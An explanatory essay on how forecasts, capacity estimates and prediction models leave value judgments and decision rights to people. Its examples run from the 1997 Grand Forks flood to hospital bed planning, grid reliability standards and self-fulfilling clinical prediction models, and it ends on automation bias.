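# Keeping human decision rights when an algorithm's output seems to settle the choice

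## Outputs, decisions and decision rights

Public agencies, hospitals, courts and companies use models and calculations to help them make decisions. A model may produce a forecast of demand, a score for a borrower's risk of default, an estimate of how many patients a ward can safely take, or a suggested course of action. These results concern what is likely or possible. A decision also requires a judgment about the drawbacks of each alternative and how much risk is acceptable, and someone entitled to make that judgment and answer for it. People often act as if the result were enough to decide, and they did so long before machine learning. A 1997 flood in the northern United States is a useful first example because the number involved was simple and the agency that issued it later examined its own role in some detail.

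### The flood at Grand Forks

Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, lie on opposite sides of the Red River of the North. Eight blizzards hit the valley in the winter of 1996–97, and in mid-February the U.S. National Weather Service rated the potential for spring flooding as severe. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds levees, wanted figures. According to a timeline the Weather Service later compiled, forecasters predicted on 27 February that the river would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The record, set in 1979, was 48.8 feet.

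The Corps planned around the higher figure. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Crosscurrents* (2007), its engineers estimated water levels along the river from the Weather Service forecasts and flood insurance studies, then added two to three feet of freeboard, the spare height left above the expected water. At Grand Forks, this came to 49 feet plus three feet of freeboard.

The figure stayed at 49 feet for more than six weeks. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought one to three inches of precipitation, which put the valley above normal. The forecasters dropped the words about normal precipitation but kept the number. On 14 April they issued their first actual crest forecast, 50 feet, and over the next four days they raised it in steps to 54. By then levees were giving way on both banks, at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet. The Corps had revised its plan after the blizzard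 to a 52-foot crest with three feet of freeboard, but *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), puts the actual protection at 52 feet, including freeboard. The river crested at 54.35 feet. Nine in ten of the 52,500 people in Grand Forks left their homes. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* of its flood assessment estimates the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion, with no deaths directly attributable to the flooding.

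The February outlook gave the height of the river under two assumptions about the weather, but not how high to build the levee. That decision depends on what another foot of levee costs, how many trucks and dry days are left, and what lies behind the levee.

The outlook also did not say what chance of overtopping the cities should accept, although choosing three feet of freeboard implicitly set one. According to a table in the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* chapter, the agency issued eleven numerical outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1996. The river rose more than three feet above the higher forecast figure in only one of those years, 1989, when it reached 44.3 feet against a forecast of about 40. A three-foot margin was therefore enough in ten of the eleven years. This is only a rough guide to the risk, because the sample is small and most of the floods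 in it were much lower than the one in 1997. Some towns would accept those odds and others would not, but the outlook gave them no odds to consider.

The cities had the right to decide when to evacuate. On the evening of 18 April, a radio host telephoned the emergency centre in Grand Forks to ask whether the fight was lost. Lisa Hedin, the Corps engineer who answered, more or less knew that it was, but by her own account she was too young and too scared to be quoted saying so. Ken Vein, the city engineer, told the host that it was time to go. Each household made its own decisions about insurance and possessions. *The Red River Flood Of 1997* (Pawley, 1999), a master's thesis on the agencies involved, describes how FEMA offers subsidised flood policies to places that restrict building on their flood plains. Residents still decide whether to buy one. Francis Schanilec of Grand Forks, whose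 basement took in eight feet of water, did not expect a flood and emptied it only the day before he had to leave.

### A wrong forecast, or a forecast used as a limit

Many people in the two cities blamed the forecasters, some in spray paint on the walls of ruined houses. "We relied on that prediction," Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks, says in MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007).

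The forecast was badly wrong at Grand Forks but right to within a foot or two at the other points on the river. Forecasters calculate the volume of water flowing past a place and then convert it into a height with a rating curve, which engineers draw from past measurements. In mid-April the forecast flow lay beyond the top of the curve, so the software extrapolated the curve. But the Red River is so flat that the same flow can produce quite different heights, and the bridges between the cities held water back. The National Weather Service found a gap of about 3.8 feet between the height it would have computed from the original extended curve and the height the river reached. It traced two feet of this to the flat channel and 0.8 feet to the bridges. It named the river's complex hydraulics as the primary reason for the error.

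Correcting the forecast upward by only half a foot or a foot at a time did harm of its own. The people fighting the flood kept preparing to add "just one more foot", in the words of the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter, until it was too late to move their effort to critical facilities and higher neighbourhoods.

The other explanation is that people mistook an estimate for a maximum. When the agency's survey team interviewed users in May 1997, many had understood 47.5 and 49 feet as the minimum and the maximum. In fact the higher figure was roughly a median. At East Grand Forks, the river had equalled or passed the higher figure issued for the year in six of twelve years, counting 1997. The National Weather Service also thought that repetition had "locked in" the 49 feet, and that people in a city that had come through the 1979 flood were reassured by a figure only 0.2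 feet above that year's record.

Roger Pielke, a policy researcher at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, drew on interviews from the same month. Excerpts in *El Niño Policy Issues*, part of the online textbook Oceanography in the 21st Century, show a similar pattern. Some officials read the forecast as a range, some as an upper bound and some as an exact value. Those who allowed for error gave estimates ranging from one foot to six. On 8 April the local newspaper reported that experts were forecasting a "maximum" crest of 49 feet.

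It would be unfair to leave the blame with the readers. The National Weather Service concluded that its two scenarios lacked the information users needed to judge a reasonable level of risk. The scenarios covered a dry spring and a normal spring, but not a wet one. Forecasters had first developed the dry scenario to help with questions about river transport, rather than as flood advice.

Neither explanation is enough. An official who understood that the river was as likely as not to exceed 49 feet might still have settled for three feet of margin, because the river had exceeded the outlook by more than that only once. A better rating curve would have produced a more accurate number, but people could still have mistaken it for a maximum. The account in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)* (Todhunter, 2011) fits the record better. It faults forecasters for communicating the uncertainty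 poorly, decision makers for misunderstanding it, and both groups for holding so firmly to what they thought most likely that neither gave adequate thought to the worst case.

### From output to decision

An *output* is anything a model or calculation returns to a person, such as the 49 feet, a credit score or a ranked list of treatments. A *forecast* is an output about what will probably happen under stated assumptions. The assumptions are part of the forecast, so it mattered that "with normal precipitation" disappeared in April while the number stayed. A *capacity estimate* is a figure for how much a system can handle while meeting some standard of service or safety, and FEMA's 52 feet of protection is an example.

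Outputs can already contain a good deal of human judgement. On 3 April the river model pointed to a peak well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower their guidance and left the published figure unchanged.

A *recommendation* is an output that names an action. "The river will probably reach 49 feet" is a forecast. To turn it into a recommendation such as "build to 52 feet", someone has to add a margin and give a reason for it. A *decision* is a commitment to one of the available actions. A *decision right* is the recognised power of a person or body to choose among those actions and answer for the choice.

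Breckenridge, a Minnesota town upstream, shows the difference between a recommendation and a decision. As its second flood crest arrived in mid-April, Corps engineers recommended a levee line that left a few businesses and around a dozen homes unprotected. The city did not want to leave anyone out. Later that night, with water spreading through the south end of town, the city asked for the line the engineers had recommended. They started work, knowing it was almost impossible to finish in the time left, and at four or five in the morning the mayor told them to stop.

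This advice came from people, not software, but the structure is the same. The engineers knew where a levee could stand and how long it would take to build. The city, which would have to face the owners, had the right to decide how much a dozen homes should count against the rest of the town, which is not an engineering question. Perhaps it decided badly, and it certainly decided too slowly, but a decision right includes the power to get things wrong.

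Pielke (1999), in *Who decides?*, examined forecasts and responsibilities in the Red River flood. As *Oceanography in the 21st Century* summarises his analysis, responsibility for decisions in a flood fight belongs at the local level, and the Weather Service should not decide how much risk a community should face. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision making*, applied a method from medical and business ethics to the same flood. They also treat responsibility for using a forecast as a separate issue from how forecasters produce and explain it.

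Pielke's principle is harder to follow than it looks. A forecaster who publishes a dry scenario and a normal one, but leaves out the wet one, has already narrowed the risks that a town can plan for. To stay out of the town's decision, the forecaster therefore has to publish more, such as the chances that the river passes 50, 52 and 54 feet. The National Weather Service moved that way after the flood. Its *Actions Taken Following the Red River of the North Flood of 1997* (1998) describes plans for a system that would account explicitly for uncertainty and so allow "objective risk-based decision making". "Objective" is slightly too strong. A probability of overtopping can be objective in the sense that anyone with the same data and model would compute it, but no improvement in the model will determine the probability at which a town stops building.

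### Informing, constraining and determining

How much choice an output leaves depends on how it relates to the decision. In the weakest case, it *informs* the decision by changing what people believe about their options while leaving all of them open. The 49-foot figure informed the design of the levees. The Corps combined it with other studies and then chose a margin, but a margin of two feet or six would have fit the outlook equally well.

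An output *constrains* a decision when it rules options out. During the flood, the river rose about an inch an hour, according to FEMA's figures. Crews were trying to raise a temporary dike four or five blocks long behind Lincoln Park, a low-lying part of Grand Forks, and Hedin recalled that they could not add a tenth of a foot, a little over an inch, in an hour. With the rates that close and the dike washing out as they worked, holding that line was no longer a realistic option. The engineers still had to decide where to fall back to, and they eventually chose South Washington Street, where a bank of crushed concrete held.

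Some constraints are less fixed than they look, because the output rules out an option only when combined with a standard somebody has chosen. For example, a levee with three feet of freeboard has a capacity of 49 feet if the freeboard must stay dry, and 52 feet if it can get wet.

Lastly, an output *determines* a decision when a rule attaches an action to it, so that nobody makes a new choice when the result comes in. For example, in the early 1970s the American national flood insurance programme adopted as its standard the flood that has a one percent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Engineers estimate the size of that flood from past flows and map the land it would cover. FEMA requires local governments to maintain building restrictions in designated flood plains, so the mapped boundary determines which plots are restricted.

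The line is less certain than its effects. In *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, Pielke calls the one percent standard an arbitrary choice for regulatory purposes and cites an estimate that errors in the calculated flood can reach half the flood's depth. After two years of major flooding, officials in Phoenix, Arizona, reclassified their "100-year flood" as a 50-year flood. A town may still reasonably prefer a fixed line to an argument over every plot. But people made the decision when they chose one percent, and whoever can amend the standard now holds the decision right.

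The same output can play different roles in different decisions. The levee designers used the February figures as information. In the Corps's budget the figures came closer to authorizing action, because the Corps used the numerical outlook to justify $8 million in early flood-fighting money. The Weather Service noted that other agencies base some actions primarily on what an outlook contains. Many residents treated the 49-foot figure as deciding whether to prepare for anything worse, although it was only information and no rule had given it that role.

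### Reliance and authority

One reason people treat an algorithm's output as the decision is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount contrary information. It leads people to act on wrong outputs (*commission errors*) and to miss problems because the system did not flag them (*omission errors*).

The Weather Service's software made an omission error possible. When it extended a rating curve past the last measured flow, the display gave a visual cue but no explicit warning, and the agency later recommended adding one. Building to 52 feet based on the 49-foot figure was a commission error in the sense that the figure was wrong. It is harder to say whether it was also a case of bias, because that depends on what else the builders had reason to believe at the time. They did raise their plans once the blizzard gave them a reason to.

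The slide can also shift authority between institutions. *Formal authority* is the right to decide under the rules, while *real authority* is effective control over the choice. In 1997 the cities had formal authority over evacuation and, as Breckenridge shows, could reject the Corps's advice on where to build a levee. But a city that builds to whatever figure the forecast office sends, plus a customary margin, has passed much of the real authority over its level of risk to the people who pick the scenarios, who may not want it. Ten years after the flood, MPR News reported that the Weather Service said it had never presented the 49-foot figure as something residents could completely rely on.

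## What forecasts and capacity estimates leave undecided

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates what a forecast contributes to a decision, such as how high to build the levees at Grand Forks, from what people have to add. The decision maker lists the available actions and the states of the world that might turn up, then puts a value on every combination of the two. The expected value of an action is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each state:

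EV(a) = Σ p(s) × v(a, s)

In this formula, a is an action, s is a state, p(s) is the probability of that state, and v(a, s) is how good or bad it is to have taken action a if s occurs. The sum covers all states, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest total.

A forecast supplies the probabilities, but people have to list the possible actions, value the outcomes, and sometimes defend the rule that combines those values with the probabilities. Averaging losses in dollars treats a one percent chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $10,000, and a town that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason to disagree. Economists usually deal with this by measuring how much a loss matters to the people who bear it instead of its dollar amount. They can then keep the averaging rule, but they also need to know the town's attitude to risk, which no forecast contains.

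### Two towns and a 30 percent forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a damaging flood. Temporary barriers cost $10,000 and would prevent all the damage. Without them, a flood would cost a riverside town $50,000 and a hill town $20,000.

Call the cost of protection C, the loss it prevents L and the probability of the flood p. A town that puts up barriers pays C whatever the river does. A town that does without them pays nothing if the river stays low and L if it floods, which averages out at p × L. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or in other words when

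p > C/L

The riverside town's threshold is 10,000/50,000, or 20 percent, so it should act on a forecast of 30 percent. The hill town's is 10,000/20,000, or 50 percent, so it should not act, though neither town has misread the forecast. If they swapped decisions, the riverside town would be $5,000 worse off on average and the hill town $4,000.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on what weather forecasts are worth to their users, traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and uses ice on a road as a typical example. The model is crude, and its simplifications hide some hard questions. For example, it assumes that the barriers always work. If they prevented only half the damage, the riverside town would be paying $10,000 to save $25,000, its threshold would rise to 40 percent, and it should leave the barriers in the depot. A flood forecast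 can therefore leave questions of fact undecided as well as questions of value, since engineers have to judge whether the barriers will hold.

The model also takes L as given, although someone has to decide whose losses count. Suppose that $35,000 of the riverside town's $50,000 loss would fall on uninsured households and $15,000 on public buildings. A council that counts only its own repair bill gets a threshold of 67 percent and does nothing, while one that also counts household losses gets 20 percent and acts. Council members who agree about the chance of a flood could still disagree about which losses to count.

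The thresholds show which improvements in a forecast are worth having. If a better model moved the estimate from 30 percent to 45, neither town would change its plans. A correction from 22 percent to 18 is much smaller, but it would reverse the riverside town's decision. A model's average accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to its usefulness. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker’s Perspective* (2025) responds by comparing conventional and machine-learning weather models on decision tasks from farming, civil protection and renewable energy, and asks how far well-calibrated forecasts lead to good decisions. (A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.)

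### How much to stock

Many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to act. The classic case is a newspaper seller who has to order tomorrow's copies today and cannot sell what is left over. In 1888, before the problem had a name, the economist Francis Edgeworth used similar mathematics to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

Say the seller loses Cu in profit for every customer who finds the stand empty, and Co for every copy left at the end of the day. An extra copy is worth ordering as long as the profit it might bring in, multiplied by the chance of selling it, exceeds the money it might waste, multiplied by the chance of not selling it. The seller should therefore keep adding copies until the probability that demand will not exceed the stock reaches

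Cu / (Cu + Co)

This fraction is the critical ratio. A demand forecast might follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 20. If a magazine costs $1 and sells for $10, the critical ratio is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, and the right order is about 126 copies. If it costs $5 and sells for $10, the ratio is 0.5 and the right order is 100. If it costs $3 and sells for $4, the ratio is 0.25 and the right order is about 87.

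The seller expects 100 people to want a copy but orders 87, because the profit margin is thin and leftovers are expensive. The seller therefore plans to run out three days in four, which would look like a mistake to anyone who knew only the forecast.

The forecast's mean is the right order only when running short and overstocking cost the same. Otherwise the seller also needs the forecast's spread, so an office that passes on "100" without the "give or take 20" makes it impossible to work out the better order. Sellers can read their costs off an invoice, but a clinic that stocks antivenom has no invoice for the harm to a snakebite patient who arrives after the last dose is gone. Whoever sets the clinic's order has still put a figure on that harm, usually without writing it down.

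### How many patients a ward can take

A capacity estimate depends on assumptions about the future, as a forecast does, though it can look more solid because it seems to describe only the building. Suppose a hospital ward has 25 beds and its patients stay five days on average. Dividing 25 by five gives a capacity of five patients a day, which would be right if each patient arrived just as another left. Real arrivals bunch together, so on some days the ward has empty beds and on others it has to send people elsewhere.

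The Erlang B formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges, gives the share of arrivals who will find every bed full. It assumes that patients arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, that the number of beds is fixed, and that a patient who finds no bed leaves instead of waiting. Only the average length of stay matters, however much individual stays vary. Multiply arrivals per day by the average stay to get the load, A, which is the number of beds the patients would fill if the ward never refused anyone. Then work up one bed at a time:

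B(0) = 1

B(n) = A × B(n−1) / (n + A × B(n−1))

B(n) is the share of arrivals refused by a ward with n beds. A ward with no beds refuses everyone, so the calculation starts at B(0) = 1. For four arrivals a day, the load is 4 × 5 = 20. The share refused falls to 20/21, or 95 percent, with one bed, 90 percent with two, and 5.0 percent with 25. Repeating the calculation for other arrival rates gives the ward's capacity under four different standards.

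| Share of patients the hospital will refuse | Arrivals per day | Admissions per day | Refusals per year | Average occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 12 | 64% |
| 2% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 26 | 69% |
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.8 | 73 | 76% |
| 10% | 4.6 | 4.1 | 167 | 82% |

All four rows describe the same ward. Simple division gives five arrivals a day, but at that rate the ward would refuse about one patient in seven.

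Moving from the top row to the bottom lets the ward treat about 335 more people a year and makes it refuse about 155 more. Whether that is a good trade depends on where the refused patients go, which the formula does not include. A refusal rate of 10 percent may be tolerable if there is a suitable bed down the corridor, but 1 percent may be too high for a coronary unit whose nearest alternative is an hour away.

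In *Dimensioning hospital wards using the Erlang loss model* (2009), De Bruin, Bekker and colleagues applied the model to 24 wards of a Dutch university hospital, using records from 2004 to 2006. The wards had 507 beds in total. They would have needed 556 to refuse no more than 2 percent of patients, 502 for a limit of 5 percent, and 445 for a limit of 10 percent. The choice between 2 and 10 percent therefore changed the requirement by 111 beds and the staff to run them. The researchers report that hospital policy makers often mentioned a 5 percent target but very often did not recognise what it implied for capacity.

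The total number of beds was almost exactly right for that target, but they were poorly distributed across wards. The coronary care unit had six beds and, by the model's estimate, refused 26 percent of its patients. The obstetrics ward had 31 beds and needed 22.

Managers more commonly plan by occupancy. According to de Bruin and colleagues, most hospitals use one target for all wards, often 85 percent. On the 25-bed ward in the table, 85 percent occupancy means refusing about 13.5 percent of patients. A manager who sets the occupancy target also sets that refusal rate, and may never see it. The Dutch hospital's records generally did not include refusals, so the researchers had to estimate them by running the formula backwards from the number of occupied beds.

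The model's predicted patterns of bed use overlapped with the observed ones by 86 percent on average, but by only 66 percent on the haematology ward, where nearly all admissions were scheduled. Some wards also opened a few extra beds on busy days, which was hard on the staff, so even the number of beds was partly a decision. Because diverting patients was a serious problem at their hospital, the researchers chose a model in which patients leave if no bed is free. Other hospital planners use models in which patients queue, so the capacity they calculate depends on how long a wait they consider acceptable. Choosing between these models means deciding whether to count diverted patients or long waits as the failure.

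### How many visitors a park can hold

Park managers had the same difficulty working out how many people a trail, river or campsite could carry. Bo Shelby and Thomas Heberlein, who studied outdoor recreation, split the problem into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. The descriptive part covers what managers can control, such as the number of permits, and what happens as a result, such as erosion or crowding. The evaluative part covers the kind of experience the park should offer and the standards that define it. Capacity is the level of use at which the impacts exceed those standards, so someone has to set the standards before a place has a capacity.

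A made-up trail shows how the two parts combine. Suppose counts show that each walker meets eight other groups when 100 people use the trail in a day, and that meetings rise in proportion to numbers. The capacity is 50 people a day if the park wants to offer solitude and sets a limit of four meetings, but 200 if it wants to offer a sociable walk to a waterfall and accepts 16. Making the route one-way might halve the meetings, which would double both capacities. An ecologist worried about the path itself could arrive at a different number, because ecological, social and physical capacities measure different impacts.

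Better counts of walkers would improve only the descriptive part of a capacity estimate. *Studies in Outdoor Recreation* notes that despite hundreds of publications on carrying capacity, attempts to apply the idea have often ended in frustration. It says the main difficulty is deciding how much change to allow. *What is visitor use management?* later treats the mix of descriptive and evaluative relationships as a core principle of the field. Fisheries scientists face a similar division when they advise on catch limits.

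The value judgment is still hard to make after managers separate it from the estimate. Visitors who hate crowds may have stopped coming, so a survey of people on the trail can make it seem less crowded than former visitors would say it was. But managers who know they are choosing between solitude and access can at least debate that choice openly instead of treating it as a dispute about the visitor count.

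### One day in ten years

Power stations break down and demand varies with the weather, so electricity planners keep more capacity than they expect to need at the yearly peak. This extra capacity is called the reserve margin. Across much of North America, planners size it so that, on average, the system runs short of generating capacity on no more than one day in ten years, a standard most of their customers have never heard of.

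Brattle's *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011) found references to the number going back to articles by Calabrese in the 1940s, but the only justification it found in the literature it surveyed was that customers were used to roughly this level of reliability. Since customers rarely complained, few people questioned it. The rarity of complaints is some evidence that the standard is not too loose, but it is no guide to whether the standard is too strict, because customers cannot see how much of their bill pays for power stations that hardly ever run.

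"One day in ten years" can also mean more than one thing. The Washington Attorney General gives two definitions in a 2026 legal filing, 0.1 shortage events a year and 2.4 hours of shortage a year. The second spreads 24 hours over ten years. Twelve two-hour shortages in a decade would just meet the second definition but would be twelve times the number the first allows. In a survey for the federal energy regulator, Brattle found that differences in definitions and accounting practices shifted reserve margins by more than five percentage points, so two regions with nominally the same standard can buy noticeably different amounts of reserve capacity.

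Even with the definition fixed, the standard doesn't measure how severe shortages are. *Relationship between Loss of Load Expectation and Frequency of Load Loss Events* (2026) points out that the expected number of shortage days gives no information about how large the shortages are, how long they last or how much energy customers go without. A brief shortfall in one suburb counts the same as an overnight blackout across a state in freezing weather.

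Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, uses batteries to illustrate the problem. In one example, the system runs short by 20 megawatt-hours and the batteries hold 6, so customers lose 14 whatever the operator does. If the operator uses the batteries as soon as the shortage begins, the shortage lasts five hours and peaks at 4 megawatts. The operator could instead cut it to four hours with the same peak, or hold the peak to 2 megawatts and let it run for eight hours. A region will favour the four-hour plan if it counts shortage hours, and the eight-hour plan if it cares about how many homes lose power at once.

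Whether a power system has enough capacity can depend on which reliability measure its regulator adopts. Australia limits unserved energy to 0.002 percent of annual demand, or about ten minutes of average demand. *Reformulating Energy Storage Capacity Accreditation Problem with Marginal Reliability Impact* (2026) modelled a system that comfortably met limits on shortage hours and unserved energy but needed 3 percent more capacity to meet the one-day-in-ten-years standard.

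Stenclik calls the traditional reliability standard an arbitrary line in the sand and wants regulators to weigh reliability openly against cost. As a region adds capacity, it spends more on power stations and loses less to blackouts, so the total cost is lowest at some intermediate level of capacity. Grid operators and utilities can design the measures and do the calculations, but in Stenclik's view regulators should set the level of reliability, because that is a decision about society and fairness.

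This division of labour is sensible, but the cost curve leaves regulators with more work than it may appear to. To draw the blackout side of the curve, someone must put a price on an hour without electricity. That hour matters little to a household that can easily wait for the power to return, and a great deal to one that relies on a home ventilator. Using an average price assumes a judgement about how much each household should count.

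### Counting data centres

A reserve margin also needs a demand forecast, and the rush to build data centres has made those forecasts openly disputed. PJM, the grid operator for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., collects requests from local transmission companies to add large new customers to its forecast. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, objected that the companies used widely varying standards for deciding which data centre projects to include. Outsiders often could not find out what those standards were. The office argued that the combined additions far exceeded recent national forecasts of data centre construction.

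The threshold for including a project sets the balance between two risks. If PJM counts a data centre that nobody builds, customers pay for power stations they don't need, but if it leaves out one that gets built, the region runs closer to a shortage. A consumer advocate and an operator responsible for preventing outages could reasonably want different thresholds for the same list of projects.

Stricter checks on planned data centres, together with new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy, cut PJM's forecast peak for the summer of 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6 percent, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. PJM also cut its 2027 forecast by about 4 gigawatts, which reduced that year's expected shortfall by more than half, to about 2.6 gigawatts, without any new power stations. But it raised its ten-year growth forecast from 3.1 to 3.6 percent a year.

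The revision did not end the problem. In July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that the auction in which it buys capacity for 2028–29 had hit its price cap and left the region 6,831 megawatts short of the one-event-in-ten-years requirement, a gap of a little over 4 percent. PJM explained that the system would run with slimmer reserves and more risk, but would not necessarily fail to serve its customers. The reserve margin was still 14.7 percent.

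Forecasts for Texas varied more widely. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), filed a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367,790 megawatts by 2032, more than four times the record at the time. KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* reports that ERCOT thought the figure too high. State law required it to file a forecast, and it had based the figure partly on what utilities told it about large customers. By late July, according to KERA News' *ERCOT* (2026), ERCOT's chief executive was telling state senators to expect roughly 175,000 megawatts, less than half as much. ERCOT has withheld official forecasts while it rebuilds its method.

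Every decision Texas's utility commission makes "really depends on the accuracy of the forecast", as Courtney Hjaltman, one of its commissioners, said in April. But even a perfect forecast would leave the commissioners to choose who pays for new lines and which customers lose power first in an emergency. The state legislature has already decided part of the second question by requiring data centres to disconnect when the grid is under strain. This reduces the demand the grid has to meet at its worst moments, so the amount of capacity Texas "needs" depends partly on that decision.

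Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, says data center developers inflate the number of grid connection requests by filing duplicates with several utilities and building wherever they can get power first. Utilities and regulators know this, he said in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026), but people in public debate treat the requests as a straightforward preview of demand. He also thinks the real growth exceeds earlier surges, such as the spread of home air conditioning in the 1950s, so dismissing the forecasts altogether would be a mistake.

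Ohio has dealt with the uncertainty by changing who bears it. Its regulators approved a settlement that requires large customers to sign 12-year contracts before a utility invests in new substations or lines for them. A developer with three speculative requests will probably not sign three contracts, so the rule should also improve the forecast. But Borenstein noted, according to Broadband Breakfast, that it also favours companies rich enough to make long commitments. No estimate of demand could show whether that is acceptable.

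### Forecasts that change what they predict

In the examples so far, people's decisions have not changed the probabilities. A flood does not become more likely because a town puts up barriers. In medicine, however, a prediction about a patient often affects the patient's treatment, which in turn affects whether the prediction comes true.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, and decides to keep treating those with the longest expected survival. Researchers build a model from past records and find, correctly, that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones,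 so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it was helping.

An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When all of them received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group lived for six months. Suppose also that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group, but that only 20 of the fast-growing group live that long without it. After the change, 60 and 20 live for six months, so the new policy has led to 20 more deaths within that time.

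A common measure of a model's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the hospital has made the patients it expected to die more likely to die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a prediction model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. They prove that a model can be both. Its performance on historical data makes no difference to whether this happens. In simulations with reasonable treatment effects, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some harmful cases.

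A model can also look less accurate because doctors acted on its predictions. Suppose it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them drugs that prevent many of the attacks. The model then looks less accurate, since many of the people it marked as high-risk stay well. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw the model, and heart attacks would rise again.

A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because survival in the fast-growing group fell from the predicted 40 percent to 20 percent. But calibration cannot be the goal either. The paper proves that, in the setting it studies, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has done nothing useful, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

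The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, one threshold, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that accuracy alone cannot rule out harm, but not how many models in use are harmful. Doctors already use some predictions in the way the example describes. The paper notes that in small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. The paper's preferred test is for hospitals to give a model to some randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest.

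The mistake in the example came before anyone set a threshold. The forecast that "forty percent of these patients will live six months" assumed that they received radiotherapy, just as the forecast of 49 feet at Grand Forks assumed normal precipitation. To decide who should have the treatment, the hospital also needed to forecast survival without it. The formula for expected value must therefore use p(s | a), the probability of each state given the action, instead of p(s). A single prediction per patient cannot provide those probabilities, however accurate it is. Even with both forecasts, the hospital would still have to decide how to weigh extra weeks of life against side effects, a question the researchers set aside when they chose to predict survival.

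### When an output does settle the choice

Sometimes a disagreement about values doesn't change the decision. If the forecaster had given the two towns a 70 percent chance of a flood, both should have put up barriers, and at 5 percent neither should have. Their decisions differ only when the forecast is between 20 and 50 percent. An output settles a choice when the same option is best under the values of each person with a stake in it.

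People who disagree about the stakes may still reach the same decision, which is worth checking before they argue. If calling in a snow crew costs $4,000 in overtime and a city caught unprepared would lose $1 million, the call is justified once the chance of snow exceeds 0.4 percent. For somebody who thinks the loss is exaggerated tenfold, the threshold is 4 percent. A forecast of 30 percent is well above both. Physical limits can have the same effect. If the newspaper stand holds only 80 copies, all three sellers should fill it, since even the most cautious would have ordered 87.

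An output also settles a choice when it leaves only one feasible option. If every bed is full and there is nobody to staff another, the next patient has to go somewhere else. Borenstein argues that utilities cannot get enough equipment in the near term to serve all the new demand for electricity. If he is right, they cannot connect every data centre now, but someone still has to decide which ones to connect first.

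An apparent limit may be a service standard, as with a levee's freeboard. If someone claims that the 25-bed ward can take only 3.5 patients a day, one can test this by asking what would happen at four. If the ward would refuse more people, the hospital has to decide how many refusals to allow.

Both conditions also depend on which options people have thought of. The Dutch hospital's coronary care, medium care and special cardiac surgery units had a total of 21 beds. They would have needed 29 to refuse no more than 5 percent of patients, and everyone who accepted that standard might have agreed that the hospital had to add eight beds. De Bruin and colleagues then calculated that a single merged unit, where a patient could use any free bed, would need 22.

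## Why people accept an output as the decision

Even when an output leaves several reasonable options open, people often take the one it points to. In some of the earliest research on this habit, in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots and gave them an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. Three in four did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts the experiment and adds that one in four pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The automated checklist tripled the error rate, but some of the pilots who followed it would probably have shut down the wrong engine anyway.

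### Effort, trust, anchors and habit

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort, and people tend to do no more mental work than a task seems to need. Mosier and colleagues built on this idea in 1998 when they defined automation bias as using automated cues in place of looking for information and thinking it through. A pilot who leaves the altitude to the autopilot may miss a slow drift because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter does not match the flight plan. Saving effort is one of the reasons for having an autopilot, so it is not a fault in itself.

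People also follow an output because they think the system is better at the job than they are. They may have heard good things about it or seen it do well. In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications although they had noticed errors in some of its displays. The missiles hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

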